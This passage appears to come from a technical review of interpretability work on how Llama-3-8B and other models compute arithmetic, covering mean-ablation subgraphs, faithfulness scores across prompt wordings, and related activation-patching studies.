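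Mamidanna and colleagues also blocked the last position's attention to the other tokens in one layer of the intact model at a time. As expected, blocking the 16th layer hurt every task and blocking the 17th hurt all but two. But blocking the 14th hurt A − B + C and A − B − C, which is harder to reconcile with the subgraph, since it replaces that layer with averages and still scores 0.995 on A − B − C. They don't explain this result. It may be because blocking attention also removes whatever that layer adds in every subtraction prompt, which an average keeps.

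### Other models and other wordings

Averaging worked less well in two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B. Neither could solve three-number problems, so Mamidanna and colleagues used two-number problems. Faithfulness was decent only up to about 11 replaced layers, and it declined gradually instead of collapsing at one layer. The researchers chose nine layers of averages, followed by seven transfer layers in Pythia and eight in GPT-J.

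| Model | A + B | A − B | A × B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.620 | 0.551 | 0.780 | 0.490 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.647 | 0.506 | 0.794 | 0.440 |

The high figures for multiplication cover few problems. The intact Pythia gets only 13% of the products right, and those are probably the easy ones, such as products with 0, 1 or 10.

In Llama-3-8B, changing the wording mattered more than changing the operation. The intact model scores at least 0.99 on every wording below except the first.

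| Prompt | Subgraph faithfulness, addition | Subgraph faithfulness, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols, as in "A+B=" | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A question, as in "What is the sum of A and B?" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| An instruction, as in "If you add A to B" | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| A word problem about cookies | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| A line of Python | 0.001 | 0.020 |

Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that word problems and code need additional components that understand language or programs. This is plausible, but averaging doesn't remove that understanding. In "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have", every word is part of the template, so an average over prompts of this form keeps whatever the first 15 layers computed about the words. It loses only the effect of each number on later positions.

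That leaves at least two explanations. An early layer may copy each number to a neighbouring word such as "cookies", where later layers may read it, or the last position may need more than two layers of attention to find the numbers in a longer text. Keeping the averages but restoring normal attention above them would help separate the two, since we would expect the model to still fail only under the first explanation.

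The final calculation is probably not the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the MLP neurons most important to arithmetic in the upper half of Llama-3-8B. They found a small set common to symbols, word problems and Python. When the model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, they copied these neurons' activations at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activations also carry information about the particular operands, so the test shows that the formats share a late stage, but it doesn't show how the operands reach that stage.

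### Why four alternatives scored zero

Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other vectors in place of their averages:

- the token's raw embedding, inserted directly after the 15th layer
- an average over prompts of the same length in which all the other tokens are random draws from the vocabulary
- the vector that results when each position attends only to itself and the start marker for 15 layers
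- the vector from an isolated pass

All four had a faithfulness of zero. According to the paper, raw embeddings and random-token averages fail because they are unlike anything the later layers normally receive, while the other two lack the background computation that identifies the input as an arithmetic problem.

The results support the second half of this explanation better than the first. The isolated pass gives the first operand the same vector as context-aware averaging, because only the start marker comes before it in both cases. The failure must therefore come from other positions. A likely source is the last position, which holds a space. The vector for an isolated space contains no information that a sum has just ended, yet the heads in the 16th layer use the vector at that position to determine where to attend. A researcher could check this by using isolated vectors for the operands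 and context-aware averages everywhere else.

In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Mamidanna and colleagues varied how many layers they replaced with averages before restricting attention. Faithfulness fell when the restriction began in roughly the first seven layers. Positions that can attend only to themselves and the start marker can't get information about the template, so the early layers probably need some context, even if they don't need the values of the other operands.

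This distinction also explains a result that seems to contradict theirs. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on expressions with three single-digit operands. Zeroing the first layer's attention output made 95.7% of the answers wrong, and zeroing the second layer's made 42.2% wrong. But zeroing also removes the template's contribution and any constant that later layers rely on. The first attention layer can therefore be necessary even if it doesn't need to move information between the operands.

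The four failures are also weaker evidence than they look, partly because two of the alternatives are nearly the same experiment. Llama uses rotary positions, so a token that attends only to itself and the start marker gets almost the same vector as in an isolated pass. The only difference is its distance from the marker. Mamidanna and colleagues also tested all four inside the subgraph, after 15 layers and with very little attention left in the layers above. Later layers with normal attention might have recovered the missing context. The zeros don't show which of the four is best or how any of them would do after one or two layers.

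### A mean depends on the prompts behind it

Let T(v) be the token's mean over a general corpus and T*(t, v) its mean over the arithmetic prompts. The live activation h splits into

h = T(v) + [T*(t, v) − T(v)] + [h − T*(t, v)].

The first bracket is task context, which is what all prompts of this form add to the token's vector at that position. A corpus-wide table discards both brackets, while context-aware averaging discards only the second. Discarding the first bracket adds its squared length to the table's expected squared error on arithmetic prompts.

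Suppose one coordinate is 1 when a number is part of a sum and 0 otherwise, and 1% of the occurrences of "20" in the corpus are in sums. For a "20" in a sum, the context-aware average is 1, the same as the live value, but the corpus-wide table stores 0.01. The distance between the two means would measure how much task context a general table loses, without altering the model.

The three-number template also contains three space tokens, one before each of the last two operands and one at the end. Context-aware averaging gives each space its own vector, whereas a static table gives all three the same one. The vector at the last position therefore already reflects the two plus signs and the equals sign before it. The method needs 310 vectors for all 1,030,301 possible sums, 101 for each operand position and one for each of the seven fixed tokens. The vectors for the start marker and the first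 operand would be the same in any prompt that begins this way, but the others depend on the template tokens before them.

Researchers sometimes have to choose these prompts carefully. In the indirect object identification task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, every prompt repeats one of its two names. An average over such prompts would keep the fact that a name is repeated, which helps to solve the task, so the paper averaged over sentences with three different names. It also averaged within one template at a time, to keep grammatical information that varies between templates.

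The same choice determines what a good score means. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the choice of ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to solve. On A + B + C, the averages already contain both plus signs, so the subgraph has to add three numbers but doesn't have to work out that addition is required. Averaging over a mixture of additions and subtractions would remove that information. If the model still succeeded, the operator tokens wouldn't need to exchange information with other tokens early either.

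For subtraction and division, the averages at B may also retain some information about A, which they are meant to remove. Mamidanna and colleagues allow only problems whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If B is 95 in A − B, then A must be between 95 and 100. If B is 60 in A ÷ B, then A must be 0 or 60, and half of the average at B comes from prompts with the correct A. Unless their sampling ignored this rule, good scores on these problems are weaker evidence that information about A isn't needed at B. Sums of three numbers never exceed 300, so the main result isn't affected.

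The main result shows only that Llama-3-8B can compute a simple sum without moving any information about the operands' values to other positions before the 16th layer. The intact model may still move some of it earlier. The result doesn't show that a general table would work at that depth, and the failure of the random-token averages is a reason to doubt that it would. But those averages are not a fair substitute for a corpus-wide table, because real text includes some arithmetic and is far more coherent than random tokens.

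### Evidence from later work

No published work up to October 2026 appears to have repeated the averaging step, but several papers test related claims. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) studied sums of two numbers of up to three digits in Llama-3-8B. Copying the last position's vector from one prompt into another never transferred the first prompt's answer at layer 16 or below, and always did from layer 17 upwards. Zeroing attention from layer 18 onwards left accuracy at 99.9% or more, while zeroing it from layer 17 reduced accuracy to about zero. Yan counts layers from one, so these results agree with the subgraph, in which the 17th layer is the last to need attention between tokens, although Yan's text sometimes puts the boundary one layer lower.

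This confirms when the information reaches the last position, but not that the operands stay separate until then. Below the boundary, copying the vectors at all the other positions together transferred the answer about 99% of the time. That would happen whether those positions held two separate numbers or the second operand's position already held the finished sum.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that attention in the middle layers carries operands to the final position, and that attention in the middle to late layers carries the operator. The subgraph may work without that late attention only because its averages already include the operator. With a corpus-wide table, it would probably need the late attention.

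Work on Qwen2.5 supports the idea that models don't store partial results. Its tokenizer splits numbers into digits, and context-aware mean ablation can't yet handle numbers that span several tokens. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) used pairs of two-step problems in which the model must find b before it can find a. Replacing the whole vector with the other prompt's, in every layer and at all five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer, produced the answer that a stored b would predict in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing an operand's own token did so in 88–90%. But in pairs with different final answers, replacing the vectors at the five positions produced the other prompt's answer 8% of the time, so those positions may carry a weak trace of the final answer.

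Merin also found a case in which a model does use an intermediate result that it never writes down. Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country containing a given city. Swapping the part of the vector at the city's name that represents the country changed the answer to match the new country 79 percentage points more often than swapping a random part did. The country depends only on the city, so if the city's name is a single token, its per-token mean could keep that information. Averaged activations can therefore work even if the early layers do a good deal of computation, as long as the computation at each token needs no information from other tokens.
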